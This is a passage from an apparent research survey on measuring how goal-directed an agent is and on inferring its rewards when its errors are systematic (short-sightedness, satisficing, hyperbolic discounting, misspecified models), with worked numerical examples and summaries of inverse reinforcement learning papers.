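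To put a score on overconfidence, let a short path lead to +10 with a probability of 70% and to −10 otherwise, so that it is worth 4 on average. A safe path is worth 6 and staying put is worth 0. An agent that believes falls are rare always takes the short path and scores 0.04 out of 1.10. If the safe path is so long that it is worth only 3, an agent that exaggerates the danger takes it anyway and scores 0.09. Both do slightly better than chance, so β is positive, but an observer who saw only the scores would think they hardly cared about the goal. (Language model agents may make similar errors: Arghal and colleagues found that their moves on grids were less often optimal when the grid was larger or more crowded, and false beliefs about the grid could be part of the reason.)

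*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also simulated optimists, who overestimate the probability of good outcomes, and pessimists, who underestimate it. When the bias was strong, the Boltzmann-rational model did not fit the agents' behavior well under any of the reward functions tested, even though that behavior was regular.

### Stopping at good enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted a theory of rational behaviour suited to the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Simon's best-known example is *satisficing*, which means searching only until an option is good enough.

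Suppose four options are worth 0, 6, 8 and 10, and a satisficer accepts anything worth at least 6. If it looks at the options in random order, it takes each of the three acceptable ones a third of the time and scores 0.17. The maximum for any prediction is 0.29, because the agent's choice among the acceptable options is random. If it looks in a fixed order that starts with the 6, it always takes the 6. Random choice among all four options also averages 6, so the score is 0 out of a possible 1.39. Both agents always avoid the worthless option, but the more predictable one gets the lower score.

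A satisficer scores higher when most options are bad. With 97 worthless options and the same three good ones, the satisficer that always takes the 6 scores 1.84 out of 4.61. If the observer instead stated the goal as "get at least 6", both satisficers in the four-option task would score 0.29, the maximum for a goal that three of the four options achieve.

### Playing safe

Risk aversion often reflects a utility function that differs from the observer's, not an error. Suppose the options are nothing, a sure $4, and an even chance of $10 or nothing, and an agent always takes the sure $4. If the observer measures utility in dollars, the gamble is worth more, $5 on average, and the agent scores 0.12 out of a possible 1.10. If the observer uses the square root of the dollars, the sure $4 is worth 2 and the gamble averages 1.58, so the agent always picks the best option and scores 1.10. *Human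 irrationality* similarly models people's distorted perception of gains and losses as ordinary planning with a transformed reward.

Some patterns of choice don't maximize expected utility under any transformation of the utility function. An agent might prefer a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4, but prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. The second choice is the same as a one-in-four chance of facing the first, with nothing otherwise, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. This condition is called *independence*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed attitudes to risk led economists to develop several theories without it.

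If the agent faces both choices equally often, its score is at most 0.15 out of 0.69, whatever utilities the observer gives to $0, $3 and $4. The utility difference between the chosen and rejected options in the second choice is always a quarter of that in the first, with the opposite sign. Any utility function that makes one choice right therefore makes the other wrong, and the wrong choice counts as a random error under the softmax, even though the agent makes the same two choices every time.

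### Plans that do not last

An agent can also change its mind on the way to a goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Such an agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

Evans and colleagues describe two people who prefer a vegetarian cafe to a doughnut shop. Alice is *naive*: she expects her future self to value things as she does now. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she reaches the shop. Beth is *sophisticated* and knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route. Alice's walk makes little sense for a perfect planner, whether the planner prefers the cafe or doughnuts, because another doughnut shop was closer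 to where she started.

Suppose the cafe is worth 10, doughnuts are worth 6, and k = 1. The cafe is six steps away by the short route and seven by the detour, and the doughnut shops are four and five steps away. At the start, the short route to the cafe has a discounted value of 10/7, or 1.43, compared with 1.20 for the nearer doughnut shop, so Alice sets off for the cafe. When she reaches the door of the farther shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the cafe, still one step away, is worth 5, so she stops for doughnuts. Beth foresees this and takes the detour, which is worth 1.25 to her at the start.

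Suppose there are five possible outings: the cafe by either of two routes, either of two doughnut shops, and staying at home, which is worth nothing. Random choice averages 6.4 in full value. Beth always gets 10 and scores 0.92, the maximum when two of the five outings tie for best. Alice always gets 6, slightly below the random average, so her β is slightly negative and she scores 0.006. Both women discount the future in the same way, but only Alice loses score. If the observer also subtracted some value for walking, Beth would lose a little too.

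People don't seem to see Alice's behaviour as random. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people one of the two walks, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the cafe. For Alice's walk, the highest-rated explanation was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's, that she avoided it. The researchers' model, which allows for both noise and hyperbolic discounting, could explain Alice's walk only by naivety or a very high level of noise, so a model that leaves out naivety can explain it only by noise.

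### Slips beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff in between. Wind pushes the agent up one square with probability 0.3. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

They calculated a known-goal score for this reward function. They also calculated an *unknown-goal score*, the highest score they could find over a whole class of utility functions, represented by a small neural network that assigns a value to each square. For comparison, the last column below gives the share of a perfect agent's non-randomness that remains at each step, assuming four moves and one best move:

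| Random actions | Known-goal score | Unknown-goal score | Non-randomness left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (optimal policy) | 37.8 | 34.3 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 | 23% |

MacDermott and colleagues report these results in two separate tables. The first row comes from their experiment on goals of different widths, and the others come from their experiment on random actions. If both experiments used the same set-up, random actions in one step out of ten remove 94% of the known-goal score but only 24% of the unknown-goal score. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 doesn't depend on that assumption, because both scores are for the same policy and come from the same table.

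MacDermott and colleagues remark that the score predictably falls as the policy becomes less optimal, but they don't explain why the known-goal score falls so steeply. A likely reason is that a random step near the top row can put the agent on a square worth −10. Accounting for these steps requires a lower β, which makes the softmax predict the agent's ordinary good moves badly. When the goal is unknown, the search can find a utility function under which the cliff is hardly worse than other squares, as in the four-action example, where changing −100 to −1 raised the score from 0.21 to 1.04.

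This is only an interpretation of the figures. The algorithm may also have stopped before it found the best β, which would also lower the known-goal score. Someone could test the interpretation by making the cliff squares worth −1 and measuring the same kind of policies again. If heavily penalized slips are responsible, the known-goal score for 10% random actions should regain most of what it lost.

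### Is the evidence only missing?

MacDermott and colleagues' caveat that missing evidence need not mean a missing goal is also a defence of low scores. On this view, Alice may still have a goal despite her score of 0.006, because the score shows only that her walks, described in this way, don't reveal one.

The defence is sound for observers who measure the wrong variables, and anyone who reports a score should repeat it. It doesn't apply to Alice's observer, who already knows that she cares about the cafe and sees everything she does. This observer lacks the right account of her errors, and measuring more variables won't provide one.

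The defence also doesn't cover agents with a negative β. The short-sighted agent provides 0.23 nats of evidence per choice, so after a hundred choices the record is more than nine billion times as probable under the hypothesis of weak avoidance as under random choice. The measure assigns this evidence to the wrong hypothesis, so an observer who collects more data becomes more confident in the wrong description.

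Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about settings with several agents, where models of this kind become too hard to compute. They argue that a failure to measure something doesn't show that it is absent, but "might be evidence of an inadequate modeling framework". The residual helps to identify such cases. It is 0.87 for the short-sighted agent and 0.82 for the agent with rare but serious slips, so the softmax misses most of the structure in the behaviour of both.

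### Should we ascribe a goal that predicts badly?

A follower of Dennett could reject the complaint. If having a goal just means that the goal is useful for predicting behaviour, then Alice has a goal only if it helps predict what she does. There would be no hidden fact about her that the score fails to measure, so her low score would be correct.

The answer is right about some agents, such as a mouse that moves by coin toss. Saying that this mouse wants cheese but is hopeless at getting it doesn't help predict its moves. But the agents in this section are highly predictable once the observer knows both the goal and the bias. The rule "takes the best reward within one step" predicts every choice of the short-sighted agent and so scores the full 1.10 nats. The rule "takes the first option worth at least 6" does the same for the orderly satisficer. Dennett's own strategy uses beliefs as well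 as desires, so an observer who can work out what an agent believes can also use it to predict an agent with a wrong map.

The rule "always takes the middle option" also predicts the short-sighted agent perfectly, without any goal, but it fails when the task changes. If we move the 10 next to the agent and the 1 far away, the short-sighted agent will take the 10. The rule predicts the 1, and the fitted softmax gives the 10 a probability of only 6%. An observer who includes the goal predicts the new choice correctly, and by Dennett's standard that is a good reason to ascribe the goal to the agent.

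*Human irrationality* offers some evidence that biased behaviour can reveal a lot about goals. In its simulations, an observer who knew the bias often learned more about the reward from a biased agent than from a perfect one. In one driving example, a perfect planner drives the same way whether it prefers high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't stays in lane, so the bias reveals the preference. But when the observer mistook a biased agent for a merely noisy one, its inferences could be worse than making none.

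The main problem with this reply is that a bias can explain too much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. With enough freedom in choosing the bias, an observer could say that Dennett's lectern wants to win at chess but has a bias towards standing still. The reply therefore works only if the observer restricts the biases in advance and keeps the same bias when the task changes. Even then, the observer can't rule out the opposite goal paired with the opposite planner, so they also have to assume, much as Shah and colleagues did in part of their work, that the agent is reasonably close to optimal. We think these requirements are acceptable, because the Boltzmann model is also a restriction chosen in advance, and a poor one for these agents.

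### Which errors matter

What decides an agent's treatment is where its errors leave it on the scale from random to perfect results. Here the agents from this section are in order of the damage:

| Agent | Score | Maximum | β | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that follow a softmax | any | – | positive | None |
| Beth, who avoids temptation | 0.92 | 0.92 | positive | None |
| Risk-averse, with a utility function to match | 1.10 | 1.10 | positive | None |
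| Rare costly slips | 0.21 | 1.39 | positive | Score too low |
| Satisficer, random order | 0.17 | 1.39 | positive | Score too low |
| Risk-averse, scored in dollars | 0.12 | 1.10 | positive | Score too low |
| Overconfident | 0.04 | 1.10 | positive | Looks almost random |
| Satisficer, fixed order | 0 | 1.39 | zero | Looks random |
| Alice, who gives in | 0.006 | 0.92 | negative | Looks random |
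| Map shifted by one, 100 doors | 0.01 | 4.61 | negative | Looks random |
| Short-sighted | 0.23 | 1.10 | negative | Looks like a weak avoider |
| Reversed map | 0.69 | 0.69 | negative | Looks like a perfect avoider |

Where a biased agent loses score depends on the task as well as the bias. A short-sighted agent loses no score when the nearest reward is also the best, and neither does an overconfident one when the risky path is worth taking. Checking whether an agent's β changes from one goal to the next might reveal a bias. In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, this check would have worked better for optimists, whose fitted β varied considerably across reward functions, than for short-sighted agents, whose β hardly varied.

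## When the goal is unknown, errors are read as preferences

To compute a known-goal score, the observer must be able to state the goal. MacDermott and colleagues also want to measure systems such as a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences, though nobody has a clear idea how. For these cases they use the unknown-goal score, which is the highest known-goal score over a class of utility functions that the observer picks.

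The agent that always takes the middle of three options scored 0 when the observer valued them at 0, 1 and 2. If the observer is free to choose the values, it can predict every choice by assigning 1 to the middle option and 0 to the other two, and the agent then scores 1.10, the maximum. The agent may want the middle option. But if it wants the best option and is wrong about which one that is, both scores are misleading, because the first makes it look undirected and the second makes it look perfectly directed at something it doesn't want.

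### How a regularity becomes a goal

Suppose the class contains every function of state and action. Any policy that gives each action some probability is then exactly soft-optimal, with β = 1, for the utility function

U(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

At the last decision, exp(U) is just π(a | s), so the softmax reproduces the policy. The soft value of the state is ln Σ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0, so future value adds nothing to the previous decision, and the same holds for every earlier one. The residual is therefore zero for every agent (policies that never take some actions are limiting cases), and the unknown-goal score equals the policy's total non-randomness.

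Here are some of the biased agents from the previous section, scored with free utilities:

| Agent | Stated goal | Free utilities | Best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.23 (β negative) | 1.10 | 1 rather than 10 |
| Satisficer, fixed order | 0 | 1.39 | 6 rather than 10 |
| Satisficer, random order | 0.17 | 0.29 | 6, 8 and 10 are equally good |
| Rare costly slips | 0.21 | 1.04 | −100 is no worse than −1 |
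| Alice, who gives in | 0.006 | 1.61 | Doughnuts from the farther shop |
| Map shifted by one, 100 doors | 0.01 | 4.61 | The door next to the cheese |

MacDermott and colleagues know about this problem. They point out that every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class is rich enough, so it would tell us little to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Their remedy is to define utility over other variables, such as the states of the environment. (They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.)

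The remedy works when different actions can lead to the same outcome. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves three goals to test: getting the cheese, avoiding it, and being indifferent to it. The mouse that always turns right scores 0 on all three. If utility can depend on where the mouse ends up, it scores 0.69 for wanting to be on the right. But in most rows of the table each action has its own outcome, so values for outcomes can represent any preference that values for actions can.

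The lamp mouse shows why it is hard to decide which variables the utility function may depend on. The mouse scores 0.19 if utility depends only on cheese. If utility can also depend on the lamp, it scores 0.69, for wanting cheese in the dark and wanting to avoid it in the light. A rule that excluded the lamp would also exclude instructions, because the two are formally no different. But MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that follows instructions shows its full goal-directedness only if the utility function can depend on the instruction.

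With a larger class of possible goals, more random variation will also look like goal-directedness. If an agent chooses among ten actions at random and the observer records 100 choices, the average score will be about 0.005 nats for a stated goal and about 0.045 nats when each action's value is a free parameter.

### One agent, four classes

The short-sighted agent can end up with 0, 1 or 10, and always takes the 1 because the 10 is too far away to see. Its score depends on what the observer allows it to want:

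| Class of utility functions | Score | Best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | 0.23 | Less reward |
| Any function in which more reward is never worse | 0.41 | A tie, explained below |
| Reward that shrinks with distance, at any rate | 1.10 | Quick rewards |
| Any value for each outcome | 1.10 | The 1 above everything else |

In the second row, no function in the class can make the 1 better than the 10. At best, a function can make them equally good, so that the model predicts each half the time and gains ln(3/2), or 0.41 nats. A function that makes the 0 and the 1 equally bad does just as well with a negative β. The measure therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants anything better than nothing from one that is avoiding the 10.

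The last two classes both contain the agent's apparent preference, so the agent gets the maximum score under either one. An agent that can't see distant rewards would behave the same way here as one that truly prefers quick rewards, or one that dislikes the number ten. A biased agent therefore loses score if the observer leaves the apparent preference out of the class, but the measure counts the bias as a goal if the observer includes it.

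Even an unbiased agent can be assigned the wrong goal. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target region in CliffWorld, the known-goal score of an optimal agent fell, but its unknown-goal score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one did. They also prove that if an agent can influence an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. An agent that pursues a result next week therefore scores at least as high for some state of affairs tomorrow, which may be only a means to that result.

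An error by a real system can be just as ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues put a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in grids that contained a key but no door for it to open. The model made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key, and it picked the key up in 17% of runs. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. If the class of utility functions includes a value for holding keys, this behaviour will probably count as a preference for keys under an unknown-goal score. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction. The behaviour might also reflect an expectation that the key would be useful, as keys are in most games.

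### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one can't rule out strange goals by preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns reward functions into policies. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the policy completely, so more data wouldn't help. They measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

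Three pairs reproduce any deterministic policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

When utilities are unconstrained, fitting them for the unknown-goal score gives essentially the greedy pair. The reversed pair is the same fit with a negative β.

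Applying a pair's planner to its reward function generates the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can have a much shorter program than the policy does. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above, so their programs cannot be much longer than the policy's. These three pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, whatever the agent wants.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest program, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also conjecture that the true explanation of a human being is more complex than the three pairs, because it would need so much detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social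 security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include facts like these, and someone would have to decide which of them are errors.

The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for simple artificial agents. "Takes the best reward within one step" describes the short-sighted agent, and may be about as short as any other description of it. In that case, favoring simple descriptions would not penalize the true description or distinguish it from equally short ones.

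Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the inference is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A few modest assumptions about planning might exclude most of the absurd pairs. For example, assuming that the agent does better than chance excludes the reversed pair, and assuming that the planner responds to rewards excludes the pair whose planner ignores them. The greedy pair is harder to exclude, because it describes a competent agent with an odd goal.

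*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes watching agents in tasks where the rewards are already known, so that an observer can learn either how the agents err or how to infer rewards directly from behaviour. If an observer knows that an agent wants food and sees it ignore distant food in many different mazes, short-sightedness becomes the better explanation. This works only if the bias stays the same in tasks where the goal is unknown. Varying the environment also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions change the state, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments, even if the observer can't identify it completely. But more environments don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which arises when the planner is unknown too.

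### Which errors an inferred goal survives

Most observers assume an error model, which may be wrong. Suppose an observer assumes one rule for how rewards produce behaviour, the agent follows another, and the observer infers a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly under the assumed rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, gives exact conditions under which this reward function is still good enough by either of two standards. To meet the weak standard, it must have the same optimal policies as the true reward function, and to meet the strong one, it must rank *all* policies in the same order.

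| Observer's model | Same optimal policies if and only if | Same ranking of all policies if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax over optimal values | The agent sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The agent follows a plain softmax, with any β above 0 |
| Soft-optimal policy, as in MEG | No simple condition known | The agent is soft-optimal, with any β above 0 |
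| Perfect optimality | Never, if the model is wrong | Never |

The agent with rare costly slips shows how the standards differ. It takes the best of its four actions 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, so a plain softmax identifies the best action. But the softmax also implies that losing 100 is no worse than losing 1, which would matter a great deal to anyone using the inferred goal to choose between second-best plans. The short-sighted agent fails even the weak standard, because the action it takes most often is not the best one.

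Even when the model is right, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), it determines the function only up to *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one step to another. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ gains γx on entering some state and loses x on leaving it. After discounting, the two changes cancel, so they don't affect any choice. They cancel only for that value of γ, so it is dangerous to assume the wrong discount factor.

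Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.89 chooses between a direct route with a reward of 1 and a detour with a reward of −90 now and 102 one step later. It values the detour at −90 + 0.89 × 102 = 0.78, so it prefers the direct route. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 will infer a goal that favours the direct route. But at that factor, the detour is worth 1.80 under the agent's real goal, more than the direct route's 1, so anyone using the inferred goal would choose the wrong route. However close the two factors are, large enough rewards of opposite sign will produce this error.

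*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* generalizes this point using a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference, for every behavioral model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the plain softmax and the soft-optimal policy.

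A similar theorem covers mistakes about how the environment works. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery grid lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One goal gives a reward of 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 per step, so the agent behaves the same way under either goal. An observer who thinks steps never slip will conclude that the agent likes to move straight right, even though the second goal gives −1 for each such move.

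These are worst-case results, so a single contrived goal is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold for a restricted class of reward functions. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition in the environment can carry a reward.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they begin with an even stronger warning. In any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but for which the squared error in the inferred goal parameters is more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the agent's probabilities only at the recorded actions. In one example, an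 agent with a particular goal favours a tiny range of actions around the recorded one by a factor of a billion, and few real biases work this way.

Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the parameters of the goal, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Then

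expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between agent and model

The divergence compares the agent's policy with the policy the model predicts for the agent's *true* goal. When β is at its best fit, this is the residual per decision for the true goal, apart from how the divergence weights the states. So if this residual is small, the agent can't mislead the observer much about its true goal.

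Hong and colleagues tested this in grids where an agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth more. The more short-sighted they made the agent, the more it preferred the nearby square, and the larger the error in the inferred value of the goal. But small divergences produced only small errors. They found the same when ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the model came closer to how people flew, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank.

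In each of these experiments the observer had to infer a single number, the value of a square or the position of a pad, so it had few ways to mistake a bias for a strange goal. Skalse and Abate instead allow every possible reward function. This difference in the range of reward functions allowed explains much of the disagreement, as it did for the short-sighted agent. Skalse and Abate also object that two sets of parameters can be close even when the goals are opposites, and that the concavity condition is opaque. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

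### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly added to the list of things an observer can mistake for a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. The fitting procedure therefore does not reveal the error. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, describes how constraints can look like preferences. Someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have to look after children. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model plays a game with a partner, the value of an action depends on what the model expects the partner to do, so that value can change while the model's preferences stay fixed.

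*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers agents that learn which of several options pays off most often. It proves that an observer who sees only an agent's actions can't distinguish an agent that misperceives some of its payoffs from an unbiased agent in a different environment. For instance, an agent that overlooks half its wins on an option that pays off 60% of the time acts like an accurate agent whose option pays off 30% of the time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same kind of ambiguity in an agent's model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in new situations under the models the observer can't rule out.

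*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an observer assumes only that a learner's average regret goes to zero, it can in general infer no more than the learner's preferred action in each state. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can also estimate the rest of the reward function, with an error bound that depends on how often the learner visited each state. The observer is then using the frequencies of the agent's mistakes as evidence about its preferences, which is misleading if the agent isn't Boltzmann rational.

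### From which goal to how much

These theorems all concern *which* goal an agent has. The score, which measures *how much* an agent is directed at a goal, is in some ways more robust. If several goals predict the behaviour equally well, the observer can't choose between them, but they all give the same score. A mouse that goes to the cheese 51% of the time and one that goes there 49% of the time have nearly the same policy but opposite best-fitting goals. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model can guarantee a good inference when differences are this small. Both mice still get a sensible score of 0.0002.

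With free utilities, the score doesn't depend on the discount factor or the model of the environment. The utility function ln π(a | s) makes every soft value zero, so future states add nothing to the value of an action. The score exactly equals the policy's non-randomness, even if the inferred goal is nonsense.

When the goal is stated, a wrong discount factor can reverse the sign of the fitted β without changing the score. Suppose the agent with the costly detour follows a softmax with β = 10, so that it takes the direct route 90% of the time. It scores 0.37 nats under the correct discount factor of 0.89. Under 0.90 it also scores 0.37, but the fitted β is −2.75, as if it were avoiding its goal. With more than two options, the score can also fall. Hong and colleagues prove bounds on the divergence that a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment can cause, and these also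 limit how much of a soft-optimal agent's non-randomness can end up in the residual. But the bounds are loose: with five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90, the limit is 9.1 nats per decision, while the highest possible score is 1.61.

The effect of the choice of class has no such limit. Changing the class raised the short-sighted agent's score from 0.23 to 1.10 without any change in its behaviour. Two observers who agree on the class will get the same score, so Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively seems too strong. But the score means little unless the observers report the class with it. With a rich class, a machine with only one working lever scores as high as any agent that always makes the same choice for a reason.

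Changing the task tests the inferred goal better than a high score does. Swapping the positions of the 1 and the 10, as in the previous section, would show that the short-sighted agent has no special liking for the 1. But the agent would take the nearby 10 whether it prefers quick rewards or can't see distant ones. The observer could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the agent still takes the near reward when it can see the distant one.

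## Other models of imperfect pursuit and what they cost

More data does not correct a wrong model of an agent's errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an observer who learns from an expert whose behaviour fits a slightly different reward from the true one, and shows that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. An observer who expects systematic errors therefore needs to replace the softmax with another way of turning a goal into predictions, but can leave the rest of the measure unchanged.

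### Slips that ignore the stakes

The simplest replacement makes all mistakes equally likely. Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use an agent that takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. With n actions, one of them best,

π(a | s) = 1 − ε if a is the best action, and ε/(n − 1) if it is not.

Under this model, the agent with rare but serious mistakes scores 1.04 nats instead of 0.21. The model suits many artificial agents, because reinforcement learning systems often explore by taking random actions at a fixed rate. But it treats all suboptimal actions alike, however bad they are. The satisficer that always takes the 6 from options worth 0, 6, 8 and 10 never takes the 10, so the best fit is ε = 1, and it scores 0.29 nats for avoiding the best option.

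Orseau and colleagues don't fit ε. They average the probability of the whole record over every ε from 0 to 1, which has a closed form. If the agent took the best action in k of T choices, the average is

1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k) · (n − 1)^(T − k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of T. For a mouse that reaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten, this is 1/495. Coin-tossing gives the same record a probability of 1/1,024, so the gain is 0.73 nats in total. The best-fitting ε would have given 1.93.

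Averaging over ε corrects for luck. The coin-tossing mouse with seven lucky successes in ten trials scored 0.08 with a fitted β, but scores −0.03 per trial with the average over ε. However, a mouse that always runs from the cheese still scores the same as one that always reaches it, because the range of ε from 0 to 1 includes agents that never take the best action.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues also change the baseline, comparing the agent hypothesis with the hypothesis that the system is a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule and has no goal. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device's move depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 such contexts, and with four possible moves in each, there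 are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices.

The calculation averages over all of these devices and over noisy ones too. If a device has made a certain move m times in T visits to a context, the probability of the same move on the next visit is (m + 1)/(T + 4). Agent and device start with equal odds, so

probability of an agent = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

The numbers below are negative log-probabilities in nats, so lower is better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by 2.7:

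| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
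| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The 66-step route shows that a system can waste many steps and still count as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, and a rule about the cell in front explains the route even less well than an inefficient search does.

The conclusion reversed when the researchers allowed one more kind of lapse, a change of goals, which warns that the result can depend on which lapses the model includes. They let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which reduces the likelihood only slightly when no switch occurs.

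The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. Choosing uniformly among four moves gives 100 steps a negative log-probability of 138.6, a better fit than either the device or the agent. The 92% for the device means only that it explains the walk less badly than the agent does. A score measured against the uniform policy would have shown that both explanations are poor.

Including a rival hypothesis matters a great deal when mistakes are regular. Suppose the lamp mouse and the mouse that slips at random, which have the same MEG, each reach the cheese in 80 of 100 trials. The rival hypothesis is that the mouse is a device that responds to the lamp and to the side the cheese is on. If the random slips are spread evenly over the situations, the agent hypothesis beats the device hypothesis by 3.8 nats, which gives a 98% probability that the random mouse is an agent. For the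 lamp mouse, the device hypothesis beats the agent hypothesis by 40 nats.

So regular errors count against agency here, whereas MEG ignores them. This is right if the lamp mouse is a machine wired to respond to light, but wrong if it wants cheese and the lamp frightens it, because the comparison doesn't allow for an agent with a regular fault. The small task also favours the device explanation, because the lamp mouse's whole rule is about as short to describe as its goal. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues point out that the neural network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, yet a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

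### A separate β for each situation

Perhaps the mouse is simply less reliable in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function of the state. In terms of rewards, the probability of a path becomes proportional to

exp( Σ β(s) · R(s) )

where the sum runs over the states on the path. This can describe a driver who is precise on the motorway and hopeless at parking. To carry the pattern over to new states, Lerner makes β(s) a weighted sum of features of the state.

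In this formula, β(s) and R(s) appear only as a product, so a path model with a varying β is an ordinary softmax for a different reward function. Lerner notes that data from one person can't separate the reward from the unreliability, and proposes using data from several people who share a goal but differ in skill. The method recovered the parameters that had generated the behaviour in a small simulated grid, but Lerner did not get to run the planned tests, which included recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked.

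The ambiguity remains even when a known-goal score fixes R, because an observer who fits β(s) is searching over all reward functions of the form β(s) · R(s). If R is never zero and β can be negative, these include every reward function on states, so the known-goal score becomes an unknown-goal score even though the stated goal hasn't changed.

### Predicting habits

Suppose someone walks to work by the longer of two routes four days in a row. Under Boltzmann rationality, the fifth day's choice depends only on the routes' values, so if β is fixed, the prediction is the same as on the first day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the softmax to whole policies instead of single actions:

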